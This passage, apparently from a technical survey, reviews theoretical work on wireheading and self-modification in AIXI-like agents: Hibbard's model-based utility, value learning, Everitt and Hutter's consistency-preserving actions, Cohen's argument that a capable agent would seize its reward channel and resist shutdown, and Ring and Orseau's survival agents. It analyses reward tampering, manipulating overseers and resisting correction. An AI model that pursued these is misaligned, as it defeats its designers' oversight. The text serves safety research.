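BoMAI limits what an agent can gain from power over its reward. Other repairs change what the agent values, so that a false reward no longer counts as success. A designer who rewards a robot for a clean floor cares about the floor, and the reward is only a report on it. An agent that also cared about the floor would have no reason to falsify the report. But an agent like AIXI has access only to its history, so someone has to specify what its percepts indicate about the floor, or about whatever else the designer wants.

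### Utility computed from a learned model

In 2012 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that an agent should infer a model of its environment from its history and then compute utility from the model's internal state. He called this a model-based utility function.

AIXI's mixture is not computable, so Hibbard works with a smaller class of hypotheses. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, admits only programs that fix the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop starts and that need a known amount of memory. Such programs always halt, and they may draw random numbers. From this class the agent picks the single most probable explanation of its history $h$,

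$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$. In Hibbard's worked example, $q$ prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8\times0.2\times0.8=0.128$. A fair coin gives them 0.125, so if $q$ is even one bit longer than the program for the coin, the agent adopts the coin. After eight 1s and two 0s, $q$ fits about seven times better than the coin and wins even if it is two bits longer.

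Suppose a designer wants a lamp to be on, and the agent sees the room through a camera that reports "bright" or "dark". The agent can press the lamp's switch or slide a white card over the lens. Once it has tried both, its best model will probably have one variable for the lamp and another for the card, and will predict "bright" whenever the lamp is on or the card is in place. An agent that values bright images is indifferent between the switch and the card. If the agent's utility is instead 1 when the model's lamp variable is on and 0 otherwise, it presses the switch, because the model predicts that the card would leave the lamp off.

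This utility is still a function of the history. Pressing the switch and inserting the card lead to the same image, but the history also contains the action, so the agent can use its model to infer whether the lamp is on. Hibbard's repair therefore leaves the loop of actions and percepts unchanged.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares such an agent to himself. He doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts from his model of the world that addiction would damage his health and his marriage, both of which he values now. He grants that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one will have much simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

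That reply covers bad models, but not a good model that the designer can't read, which is the more serious difficulty. The agent learns its model after the designer has written the utility function, so the designer must describe the lamp in advance and hope that the description matches some structure in the finished program. Hibbard acknowledged in 2012 that such descriptions are prior assumptions about the environment, and that the method therefore cannot work in arbitrary environments. He still expected it to work for agents designed to act in the physical world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, are less hopeful, because the designer may want something as vague as human happiness and the agent may represent the world in a form as opaque as a neural network. Reward has neither problem, since a person can reward a result without being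 able to define it.

Everitt and Hutter also show that computing utility from the state of the world does not by itself prevent wireheading, because the agent's sensors are part of the world and its utility function might refer to them. They split the state into an inner state $\check s$, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion $d_s$, which describes what has happened to the sensors. If utility depends only on $\check s$, the agent gains nothing by altering $d_s$. If altering the sensors can change a state's utility by at most $\varepsilon$, the agent gains at most $\varepsilon$ by doing so. But a designer could write a utility function whose value is the reward the sensors report, and an agent with that function would wirehead as readily as AIXI.

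### When the agent changes the people who judge it

The delusion box falsifies a report, but an agent could instead change the people who make the report. Hutter noted in his 2005 book that an agent rewarded by humans might manipulate or threaten them. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator and tried to rule it out with a further use of the learned model.

In Hibbard's proposal, the agent's model simulates people at some moment, has them picture a course of events, and combines the values they give it. The designer must choose which moment to use. If the agent always consults people as they are at the latest step, it keeps up with changes in their values but can gain by making them easier to please. Using people from the same moment in every calculation removes that incentive, but the designer must then keep moving the moment forward to follow real changes in human values. Each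 move changes the standard by which the agent judges its actions, and Hibbard fears that the agent would rewrite its own definition to keep the moment fixed.

His solution is to consult people as they were just before each action, but to record a value of 0 for any action that made people more generous judges. Let $V_n$ be the value that people, as they are at step $n$, give to the events since action $a_i$, and let $V_{i-1}$ be the value that people just before the action would have given to the same events. The difference

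$$\delta(n)=V_n-V_{i-1}$$

measures only the change in the people, because the events are the same in both terms. If the agent gives everyone a drug that makes them content with anything, people from before the drug might rate what followed at 0.3 and the drugged people at 0.9. The difference is 0.6, and the agent records the action as worthless.

Hibbard offers three versions of the test without choosing between them. The strictest requires $\delta(n)\le 0$ at every step since the action. A milder one requires only that the differences sum to zero or less. The third multiplies each difference by the number of steps since the action, counting from one, before summing them, so that lasting changes count more than passing ones. For example, the differences $-0.3$, 0 and 0.2 sum to $-0.1$, so the action passes the milder test. Weighted by 1, 2 and 3, they sum to 0.3, so it fails the third. It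 also fails the strictest test because the last difference is positive.

The test applies only to past actions. Hibbard's agent adds the recorded values to its observations, and its model learns from them to predict the value of the next action. The agent will avoid a new way of corrupting people only if the model generalises correctly from the old ways. Hibbard says it is hard to imagine a proof that it will, and suggests that safety may have to rest on statistical confidence instead. The strictest test would also penalise some things people want. Someone who learns to read may come to value a library more, and an agent that taught them would record a value of 0 for the lesson.

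### Learning which utility function is right

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the designer should not write down a single utility function. He objected to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, because it can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. No human has that goal for the agent, so the agent's goal will often conflict with its designers' goals. A designer can make reward depend on doing the task, but the agent then does the task only as a means to reward and will abandon it once it finds an easier way to get reward.

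Dewey's value learner holds a probability distribution over utility functions. After history $h$ it takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h_m}P(h_m\mid ha)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h_m)\,u(h_m).$$

The outer sum runs over the complete histories $h_m$ that might follow $ha$. The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions $u$ and weights the utility each gives to $h_m$ by the probability that $u$ is the right one, given $h_m$. The designer has to supply $P(u\mid h_m)$, which determines what counts as evidence about the unknown utility, and so how useful or dangerous the agent is.

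For example, suppose an agent must serve a guest who wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. The coffee is good, so it is worth 1 to a guest who wants coffee, but the tea is stale, so it is worth only 0.5 to a guest who wants tea. The wrong drink is worth 0.

| What the agent does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Serves tea without asking | $0.6\times0.5=0.3$ |
| Serves coffee without asking | 0.4 |
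| Asks, then serves what the guest wants | $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times1=0.7$ |

The agent consults people because it takes into account the evidence it will have at the end. A designer does not need to add a rule for this, just as AIXI needs no added reward for exploring.

The same feature can lead the agent to tamper with the evidence. Suppose it can ask a leading question to which every guest answers "coffee". If $P(u\mid h_m)$ ignores how the agent phrased the question, the agent becomes certain that the guest wants coffee, serves it, and expects a utility of 1. It therefore prefers the leading question to the honest one. If $P(u\mid h_m)$ accounts for the phrasing, the answer carries no information and the plan's expected utility is 0.4. Value learning prevents manipulation only if the designer specifies $P(u\mid h_m)$ well enough to make this correction for every trick the agent might find.

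*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020) cites a more obvious case, in which an algorithm asks a user for a password and is rewarded when the user enters the right one, so it has a reason to tell the user the password. According to the paper, an agent cannot manipulate its learning process at all if the process is "uninfluenceable". Learning the goal is then much like ordinary Bayesian learning about a fact, such as the guest's taste, which is the same whichever question the agent asks. The paper also identifies a weaker property, unriggability, under which no action changes what the agent can expect to learn on average.

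### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter combined value learning with ordinary reward in a scheme they call value reinforcement learning. Their agents treat the reward as evidence about the true utility function and do not value it for its own sake. They study the scheme in the simplest setting, where the agent takes one action and receives one reward.

An action $a$ leads to a state $s$. A person or program with the true utility function $u^*$ observes the state and issues an inner reward $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent sees only $r=d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ is the identity if the sensors are intact and another function if the agent has tampered with them. The function $d_s$ acts as a delusion box that can alter only the reward.

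The agent has two sets of beliefs. One, $B$, concerns what will happen: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that an action leads to a state, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ there. The other, $C$, concerns what is worth wanting, and gives each utility function a prior probability $C(u)$. It implies a prediction of its own about reward. The probability $C(r\mid s)$ is the total prior weight of the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$. When a reward arrives, the agent discards every utility function that disagrees with it and rescales the rest to obtain $C(u\mid s,r)$. The value of an action is then

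$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

On its own, this leaves the agent behaving like any other reward maximiser. After reward $r$ in state $s$, only functions with $u(s)=r$ remain, so the average of $u(s)$ over them is $r$, and the formula reduces to expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's choice of actions. It may take an action only if, in every state that the action might lead to, both sets of beliefs predict the same rewards:

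$$B(s\mid a)>0\;\Longrightarrow\;B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\ \text{ for all } r.$$

They call such actions consistency preserving. If the agent fixes its sensor to report 1, $B$ predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while $C$ still predicts it only to the extent that the candidate utility functions assign the state a value of 1. The predictions differ, so the restriction rules the action out. Because the agent only has to compare two of its own predictions, the designer does not have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor or find the sensor in the agent's model.

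Their example is a chess-playing agent that is unsure whether it should avoid losing. Its possible next states are a level game and a lost one. It considers two utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, which both assign 0 to a level game. A lost game is worth $-1$ under $u_1$ and 1 under $u_2$. The true function is $u_1$, which the agent considers more likely, with prior $C(u_1)=2/3$ and $C(u_2)=1/3$.

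| Action | Reward the agent expects to see | Value without the restriction | Value with the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level, sensor intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, sensor intact | $-1$ with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | $-1/3$ | $-1/3$ |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | not allowed |

Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to report a reward of 1. That reward in a lost game is compatible only with $u_2$, so the agent becomes certain that its designer wanted it to lose, and it counts the loss as a success. It has shifted its evidence towards the goal that was easier to satisfy. With the restriction, it keeps the game level.

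Everitt and Hutter adapt the restriction from a principle in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which studies agents that have an interest in which values they end up learning. The principle is that an agent's choice of action should not by itself change what it expects to believe about the right values. They compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. A deluded agent decides to look and holds a picture of milk in front of its eyes.

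The proof is short. For a permitted action, $C(r\mid s)$ can replace $B(r\mid s)$, and averaging the agent's later beliefs over the possible rewards gives

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u).$$

The expected later belief equals the prior. Substituting this into the value formula yields the theorem,

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

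Reward no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent ranks the permitted actions by the states they lead to, and it judges those states by its current beliefs about the right utility function.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires at least one permitted action. To be useful, it also requires $B$ and $C$ to predict the same rewards wherever the sensors are intact, since otherwise the restriction would forbid honest actions as well as dishonest ones. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in general. For finite sets of rewards and utility functions, they show how to compute $C$ from $B$, given a few states in which the designer knows that the sensors work. In the chess example, one such state is enough. If $B$ assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of $-1$ for an honestly lost game, then $C(u_1)$ must be 2/3. A level game would not help determine $C$, because both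 utility functions give it 0. In a simulation with seven rewards and ten utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The simulated world combined each of five inner states with four sensor conditions. A reward-maximising agent always chose the condition that reported the highest reward, whereas under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with an intact sensor.

The restriction is also very demanding, because it must hold in every state the action might lead to, however improbable. If an action has one chance in a billion of damaging the reward sensor, the two predictions differ in that state and the agent is not allowed to take the action. An agent with AIXI's prior assigns some probability to almost anything, so it would probably find no permitted action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the restriction could hold on average over states instead, but do not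 prove a theorem for that version.

Another problem is that an agent with no incentive to tamper may still learn the wrong values. Suppose the prior gave $u_1$ and $u_2$ equal probability, and the agent could rewire its sensor to swap 1 and $-1$. In a lost game both rewards would be equally likely with or without the swap, so the restriction permits it. The agent's expected belief stays at one half, but it would always draw the wrong conclusion. If the person issues $-1$, for example, the agent reads 1 and infers that it ought to lose. The learning process is then unriggable, but the agent can still influence it. (With the original prior of 2/3, the definition forbids the swap in a lost game, although Everitt and Hutter list it among the permitted delusions.) Everitt and Hutter handle such cases by assuming that sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with them. Since the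 agent gains nothing from the swap, and tampering usually takes effort, they expect it not to tamper. That is plausible for an agent with better things to do, but it is an assumption about the agent's circumstances and does not follow from the theorem.

The theorem covers a single action. A simpler design would give the agent the final formula and update $C(u)$ after each reward. Everitt and Hutter reject it because the agent would then maximise a different utility at every step and would have a reason to prevent its own learning. They expect their own agent to avoid this, since its value formula already accounts for its later beliefs. They leave open whether it does so over many steps, where an early action can affect all later evidence.

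### Why a capable agent would intervene in its reward

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agents had already discovered the delusion box. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a capable agent would make that discovery even if its designers judged its work without error. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

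Cohen starts by granting the designers a magic box whose screen shows, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The box solves the problem of judging the state of the world, but the number still has to reach the agent. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the digits from the image, and a wire carries the result to the agent as its reward. At least two hypotheses fit all the agent's past rewards. The screen hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the screen, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number in the camera's image. The two make identical predictions as long as nothing comes between the camera and the screen. Cohen calls the screen hypothesis "distal" and the camera hypothesis "proximal", because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation.

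The argument makes these assumptions about the agent and its situation:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises when information is worth its cost.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the screen hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. Gaining lasting control over the reward is possible.

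The test could be as simple as holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the screen hypothesis. From then on it maximises the number that the camera sees.

Whether the agent runs the test depends on how much reward it expects to gain from knowing the result. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1, earns 0.6 per step by improving the world, and could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera. Over a thousand steps, the knowledge is worth about $0.1\times0.4\times1000=40$, and the agent gives up at most one step's reward to test. If the probability were $10^{-9}$ and only five steps remained, the knowledge would be worth about $2\times10^{-9}$, and the agent would be right not to test.

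Cohen expects some of the assumptions to fail for some agents. A chess program could in principle represent the hypothesis that it runs on a computer on Earth and receives reward when that computer registers a win. That hypothesis is far more complicated than the one that winning at chess brings reward, so the assumption about bias fails, and a program that can only move chess pieces would struggle to test the difference. An agent that has to understand cameras and computers for its work already has most of what it needs to represent the camera hypothesis. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he thinks an agent he designed could be safe because it violates the assumption about rational planning. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy that assumption.

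One of his interviewers suggested showing the agent the trick during training, by holding paper in front of the camera a few times and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This is slightly more complicated than the original camera hypothesis, but it fits the new data. He did not rule out that a long series of such measures could make every hypothesis of this kind too complicated to consider, and said he would like people to investigate this.

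The argument that tampering leads to catastrophe relies on the agent's long horizon. Covering the camera with a piece of paper would bring high reward until someone noticed and switched the agent off. To keep its reward, the agent has to prevent that, and any further increase in security is worth something to it. In Cohen's example, an agent that can raise its probability of maximum reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$ will do so, because its objective does not penalize effort. He concludes that it would take over the world if it could. The argument also requires the agent to win against the people trying to stop it, which depends on its abilities and does not follow from its goal.

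Cohen and his co-authors extend the argument to agents that learn goals from people, including agents in assistance games, where a person knows the goal and the agent has to infer it from what the person does. The agent observes the person's behaviour through a keyboard or a camera, much as with the number on the screen. It might treat the person's actions as evidence of the goal, or it might treat the recorded actions that way, whatever produced them. If it settles on the recordings, it has a reason to control them, just as the chess-playing agent had a reason to tamper with its sensor.

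This extension is weaker than the original argument. A reward maximiser that covers the camera finds out which hypothesis was right because it receives the reward it is trying to maximise, whereas an agent in an assistance game never receives the utility it is trying to maximise. If it types on the person's keyboard, it sees new keystrokes, but it cannot learn from any result whether those keystrokes define the goal. Its conclusion therefore depends on its initial bias, which a designer can partly control. The Hear This Idea interview itself includes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour, among the possible ways to avoid tampering, along with short-sighted agents, risk-averse agents and imitation of humans.

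### Reward as a signal from the designer

A critic replied in 2026 that the model leaves out the purpose of reward, which is to communicate what behaviour the designer wants. AIXI's formalism instead treats the sum of rewards as the goal. This simplification is harmless for an agent playing a computer game it is too weak to cheat. For stronger agents, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that no schedule of rewards will convey the designer's wishes to a learner of this type. The critic accepts this conclusion but finds it unsurprising, because the problem such a learner solves never required the reward to convey anything.

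On this view, AIXI's wireheading comes from a badly chosen problem, not from the boundary between agent and environment. Developers choose training methods partly because those methods let them communicate with the model. They first train it on large amounts of data, then apply reinforcement learning in short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes are easier to judge, and the earlier training makes it easier to predict how the model will generalise. Agents with longer horizons would be useful only if their designers could still communicate with them, so the critic doubts that developers will move towards AIXI as agents become more capable.

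The critic also objects to extending the argument to assistance games. The extension pairs an agent whose ability to learn is at its theoretical limit with a person who has only the crudest possible way of communicating, which the critic finds odd. It also relies on a rough analogy with AIXI to rank hypotheses about the goal, although AIXI does not solve assistance games. Finally, people learn what others want without trying to seize control of the evidence, even though they know that everything they learn about each other comes through their eyes and ears.

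Much of this agrees with Dewey, who had already argued that maximising reward is the wrong goal, and value reinforcement learning tries to state mathematically that reward is evidence. The difficulties of that attempt weaken the reply somewhat. Once a designer specifies how reward bears on the goal, the agent may find it easier to change the reward than to achieve the goal, and Everitt and Hutter could rule this out only for one action at a time and under strong assumptions. The critic's appeal to current practice is also limited, because current systems may only fail to meet Cohen's assumptions while their episodes are short enough to judge and the channel is hard to reach. The critic grants that this combination may not last, and would be persuaded by a series of agents, each better at assistance games than the one before, starting with one that resembles present systems and ending with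 one that ignores the signal as AIXI does.

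## Agents that can rewrite their own code

The agents described so far can deceive themselves, but their programs stay intact. When an agent runs on a physical computer, however, the agent and other things in the world may be able to write to the memory that holds its program.

### The simpleton offer

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent rewrite its code and let the environment read that code. In each cycle, the agent outputs an ordinary action and the program that will choose its next action. To remain unchanged, it outputs a copy of its current program. A device outside the environment then runs the chosen program.

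Self-modification differs from learning because it replaces the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. AIXI's behaviour changes as evidence comes in, but only because it applies the same rule to a longer history.

Since the environment can read the agent's code, it can also reward the agent for having particular code. Orseau and Ring use this in a test they call the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get any other way, on condition that it makes itself unable to do anything but a default action from then on. A simpleton takes that action in every cycle and never changes its program, so the agent can't later reverse its decision.

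An agent that maximises expected reward accepts the offer if it trusts it enough. Suppose the agent can earn 0.6 per step on its own. As a simpleton, it would earn 1 per step if the offer is honest and 0 if it is not, and waiting would bring no further evidence. The agent then accepts if it thinks the probability that the offer is honest is above 0.6. If it is wrong, it cannot reverse the change, whereas an agent that finds its delusion box useless can go back to work.

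The environment could also offer something other than reward. A goal-seeking agent would accept if the environment promised to bring about its goal sooner than the agent could. Even the knowledge-seeking agent might accept an offer of this kind. It ignores the delusion box because the box can only return what the agent put into it, but an environment may be able to supply observations that the agent could never have obtained by experiment. The simpleton could not use these observations, but the utility function would still count them because it depends only on the history. The prediction-seeking agent is less likely to accept. In a deterministic computable world it makes a limited number of errors in its lifetime, so it soon earns almost the maximum without help.

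Each of these agents acts correctly by its own standard. It values something in its history and treats its intelligence as a means to that end, so it will give up its intelligence if doing so gets it enough of what it values. Orseau and Ring call an agent mortal if it can change itself so that it no longer optimises its utility function.

### When the environment can write the code

Ring and Orseau went one step further in their paper on the delusion box and let the environment change the agent's program too. An action now has three parts and a percept has two:

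$$a_t=\langle d_t,\;a^e_t,\;c'_t\rangle,\qquad o_t=\langle o''_t,\;c_t\rangle .$$

As before, $d_t$ is the program for the delusion box and $a^e_t$ is the action sent to the inner environment. The new part, $c'_t$, is the program that the agent proposes for its next step. The environment returns a program $c_t$, which may differ from $c'_t$, and the external device runs $c_t$. The rest of the percept, $o''_t$, is the ordinary observation after it passes through the box.

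An agent in this position cannot assume, as AIXI does, that a perfect maximiser will make each future choice. Ring and Orseau therefore replace the inner maximum in the formula with the choice that the new program would actually make. If $h'=hao$ is the history after one more cycle and $c$ is the program contained in $o$, the value of an action is

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\Bigl[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t\bigl(h'\,c(h')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

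Here $c(h')$ is the action that program $c$ takes after history $h'$. If the agent considers becoming a simpleton, the value includes what would happen if the simpleton chose the actions from then on. The utility function $u$ stays the same throughout, so the agent judges its successor's actions by its present standard. The agent's original program, $c_0$, picks the action with the highest value under this formula.

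Because programs can now change, Ring and Orseau can define a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code. Its utility is 1 at each step where $c_t=c_0$ and 0 otherwise, and it looks $m$ steps ahead, as the reward-seeker does. It has some reason to explore, since understanding its surroundings helps it avoid danger.

According to Statement 5, though, the survival agent stops exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe a world in which action 1 is safe, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. The deletion works as a punishment for the survival agent. Once the agent considers this world probable enough, it never takes action 0 again. The real environment may have stopped behaving this way after the agent's last attempt, but the agent will never find out. Orseau had already used the same technique to show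 that AIXI can stop exploring.

The survival agent usually has no reason to use the delusion box, because the box gives it no information about threats to its code. The exception is a world that modifies agents for not using the box.

### A reward-seeker that protects its code

Statement 6 is the best-known result of the paper. It compares the survival agent with a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box, and it assumes the following special conditions:

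- The agent's program can only be the original one or a simpleton. The simpleton always sends the same action to the inner environment, keeps itself as its program, and sets the box to output 0.
- The percept has room for everything the inner environment produces, including the true reward, next to the reward that comes from the box. The agent can therefore fake its reward without losing sight of the world.
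- Both agents are the "optimal" versions, which know the true environment and have nothing to learn.

Under these conditions the two agents behave identically. Their horizons are the same, so Ring and Orseau only have to show that their utilities are too. As long as the reward-seeker's original program is running, it sets the box to output 1, because any lower reward would mean that it was not acting optimally. If the simpleton is running, the box outputs 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is in place, which is how the survival agent measures success. (The argument uses the program from the previous step where the definition uses the current one, which makes little difference over a long horizon.)

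Ring and Orseau add that the learning version of the reward-seeker should behave the same way in the limit. They also think the result applies more widely, so that real reward-seekers with access to a delusion box can, under reasonable circumstances, behave exactly like survival agents.

That generalisation depends heavily on its first condition. Suppose the environment could also install a short program that sets the box to 1 forever and does nothing else. The reward-seeker would not mind the replacement, while the survival agent would resist it. The two also respond differently to the simpleton offer, since the reward-seeker gives up its program for enough reward and the survival agent refuses any amount. The reward-seeker protects its program only as far as its supply of reward depends on that program. In a dangerous world it may depend on it heavily, because a program that can only set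 the box to 1 cannot defend the box against anyone.

The other agents face a harder choice, because they have to replace their observations to benefit from the box. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then delude itself. Or it might pursue the real goal and leave the box alone, unless the pursuit were too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent can also come to resemble the survival agent. Ring and Orseau consider a simpleton that passes on the inner environment's output unchanged. Becoming this simpleton would cause many prediction errors in a complex world, so the agent tries to avoid it. But a learning agent that has replaced its observations with predictable ones cannot see approaching threats, and watching for them also causes prediction errors.

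Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this for a similar agent, which earns utility 1 whenever its next percept surprises it. That agent must keep its program intact to be surprised, but this does not guarantee surprises, so it still has to look for them. The knowledge-seeking agent likewise protects its code so that it can keep learning. The threat of modification makes it more cautious, but it still has a reason to interact with the real world.

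### Three ways to value a changed self

Ring and Orseau built foresight into their agents. Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked what happens when a designer leaves it out, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Steve Omohundro had argued in an influential 2008 paper that almost any intelligent system will protect its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt and colleagues looked for the conditions under which this argument holds.

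"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" describes two models of self-modification. In one, the agent chooses its next policy as part of each action. In the other, it chooses its next utility function, which in turn changes its policy. In both models, the agent can make any available modification at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but if an agent with this much freedom doesn't modify itself, a more limited one has fewer ways to go wrong.

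In the policy model, a policy maps histories to actions, and actions contain policies. There are always more possible policies than actions, so the actions cannot include every policy. The agent therefore chooses from a list of names, such as all computer programs, and some policies have no name.

Take a history $h$, an action $a$, a percept $e$, and the extended history $h'=hae$. Let $u_t$ be the agent's current utility function and $u_{t+1}$ the one it will have after the action. Let $\pi$ be its current policy and $\pi_{t+1}$ the next one. A factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 discounts each later step. The three value functions are

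$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(ha)&=\mathbb E_e\bigl[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\bigr],\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha)&=\mathbb E_e\bigl[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\bigr],\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha)&=\mathbb E_e\bigl[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

Each $V$ is the value of the rest of the future, calculated by the same rule as the $Q$ on its line. The subscript in $V_t$ means that the agent uses $u_t$ to judge all later steps. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function throughout but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function throughout, but it works out what its modified self would do.

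Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent receives rewards for legal moves and for winning, and its utility function $u_1$ is the latest reward. It then discovers a bug in the interface that lets it replace its utility function with $u'$, which always returns 1, by typing a certain command instead of a move.

Suppose careful play brings an average reward of 0.5 per step, careless play brings 0.1, and $\gamma=0.9$. A constant utility of $x$ per step is then worth $x/(1-0.9)=10x$. Suppose also that the agent can switch to $u'$ without making its current move worse. After the switch, it values every move equally, so it plays carelessly.

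| Agent | Value of keeping $u_1$ | Value of switching to $u'$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | $0.5+0.9\times1=1.4$ | Keeps $u_1$ |

The hedonistic agent counts a utility of 1 at every future step, because that is what $u'$ will return. The ignorant agent believes it will carry on playing carefully, so it sees no difference between switching and not switching. The realistic agent counts one more step of careful play and careless play after that. Only the realistic agent correctly values switching at 1.4, as judged by $u_1$.

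The theorems generalise the three rows. For a hedonistic agent, always switching to a utility function that returns 1 is optimal because it achieves the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a self-modification have the same value, so the agent may damage itself by accident. For a realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function, $u_1$.

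The last proof goes step by step, assuming at each step that the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act badly after some possible percept. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, adopting this policy would lower its expected utility. The agent's current policy is optimal and won't choose a lower-value option, so the agent rejects the new policy. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent can reach, so a new policy may still contain foolish instructions for situations that its own actions rule out.

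Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This is also true of ignorant agents, even though they have many disastrous policies of equal value. The result for realistic agents is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function foresees the effects of modifications and judges them by its current utility function. They remark that the good performance of realistic agents needs almost no proof, since the realistic value function is the expected amount of what the designer asked for. Their list of ways to go wrong is more useful. The three value functions do not cover an agent that foresees its future policy but judges by its future utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent also switches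 to $u'$, so foresight alone is not enough.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem is about the agent's utility function, not the evidence the agent evaluates with it. A realistic chess agent whose utility is its reward would leave its utility function alone, but it might still hack the chess program to report a win after every move. The realistic value function does not prevent this behavior, which is called wireheading.

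A realistic agent also protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. If the designer made an error in $u_1$ and tries to correct it, the agent will resist, because the correction is a loss according to $u_1$. For the same reason, a realistic agent that updates $u_1$ as it learns would rather stop learning, as would the simpler design that Everitt and Hutter rejected. A realistic agent made to explore by taking occasional random actions has a reason to remove those too, since they usually lower its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues list all three as open problems.

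The theorem makes two further assumptions that matter for embedded agents. The first is that the agent already knows which of its actions modify it and what the modifications do, whereas a real agent would have to learn this, perhaps by trying. The second is that percepts do not depend on the modifications. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals are private to some degree. It rules out the simpleton offer, because an environment that cannot react to the agent's code cannot reward a change to it. Orseau and Ring's agents, whose value function is equivalent to the realistic one, foresee every effect of becoming a simpleton, judge it by their current utility function, and accept the offer. The theorem's claim that self-modification is harmless therefore applies only when nothing outside the agent is reading its code.

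### The device outside the world

In both 2011 papers, only the text of the agent's program is in the environment. The program still runs outside the environment, as in AIXI, and because the external device has unlimited speed, running it takes no time in the world. It also uses none of the world's energy or memory, and nothing can interrupt it halfway. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a spectrum of partially embedded agents that starts with AIXI and gradually moves parts of the agent into the environment.

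The external device removes the most common reason for changing a program, which is to make it faster. Everitt and colleagues avoid penalizing self-modification itself, so that an agent can still change its code to save computing time. But their utility functions depend only on actions and percepts, and there is no penalty for computation, so the agent gains nothing by saving time.

Death in these models likewise means that the device runs a different program. The agent's percepts continue, and its original utility function still applies to them. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) instead represents death as semimeasure loss.

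### A game that AIXI cannot win

In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simulated world called Botworld to show what happens when AIXI's program is inside the world and AIXI cannot change it. Robots in Botworld move around a grid, carry cargo, and run programs stored in their own computers' registers, which other robots can inspect.

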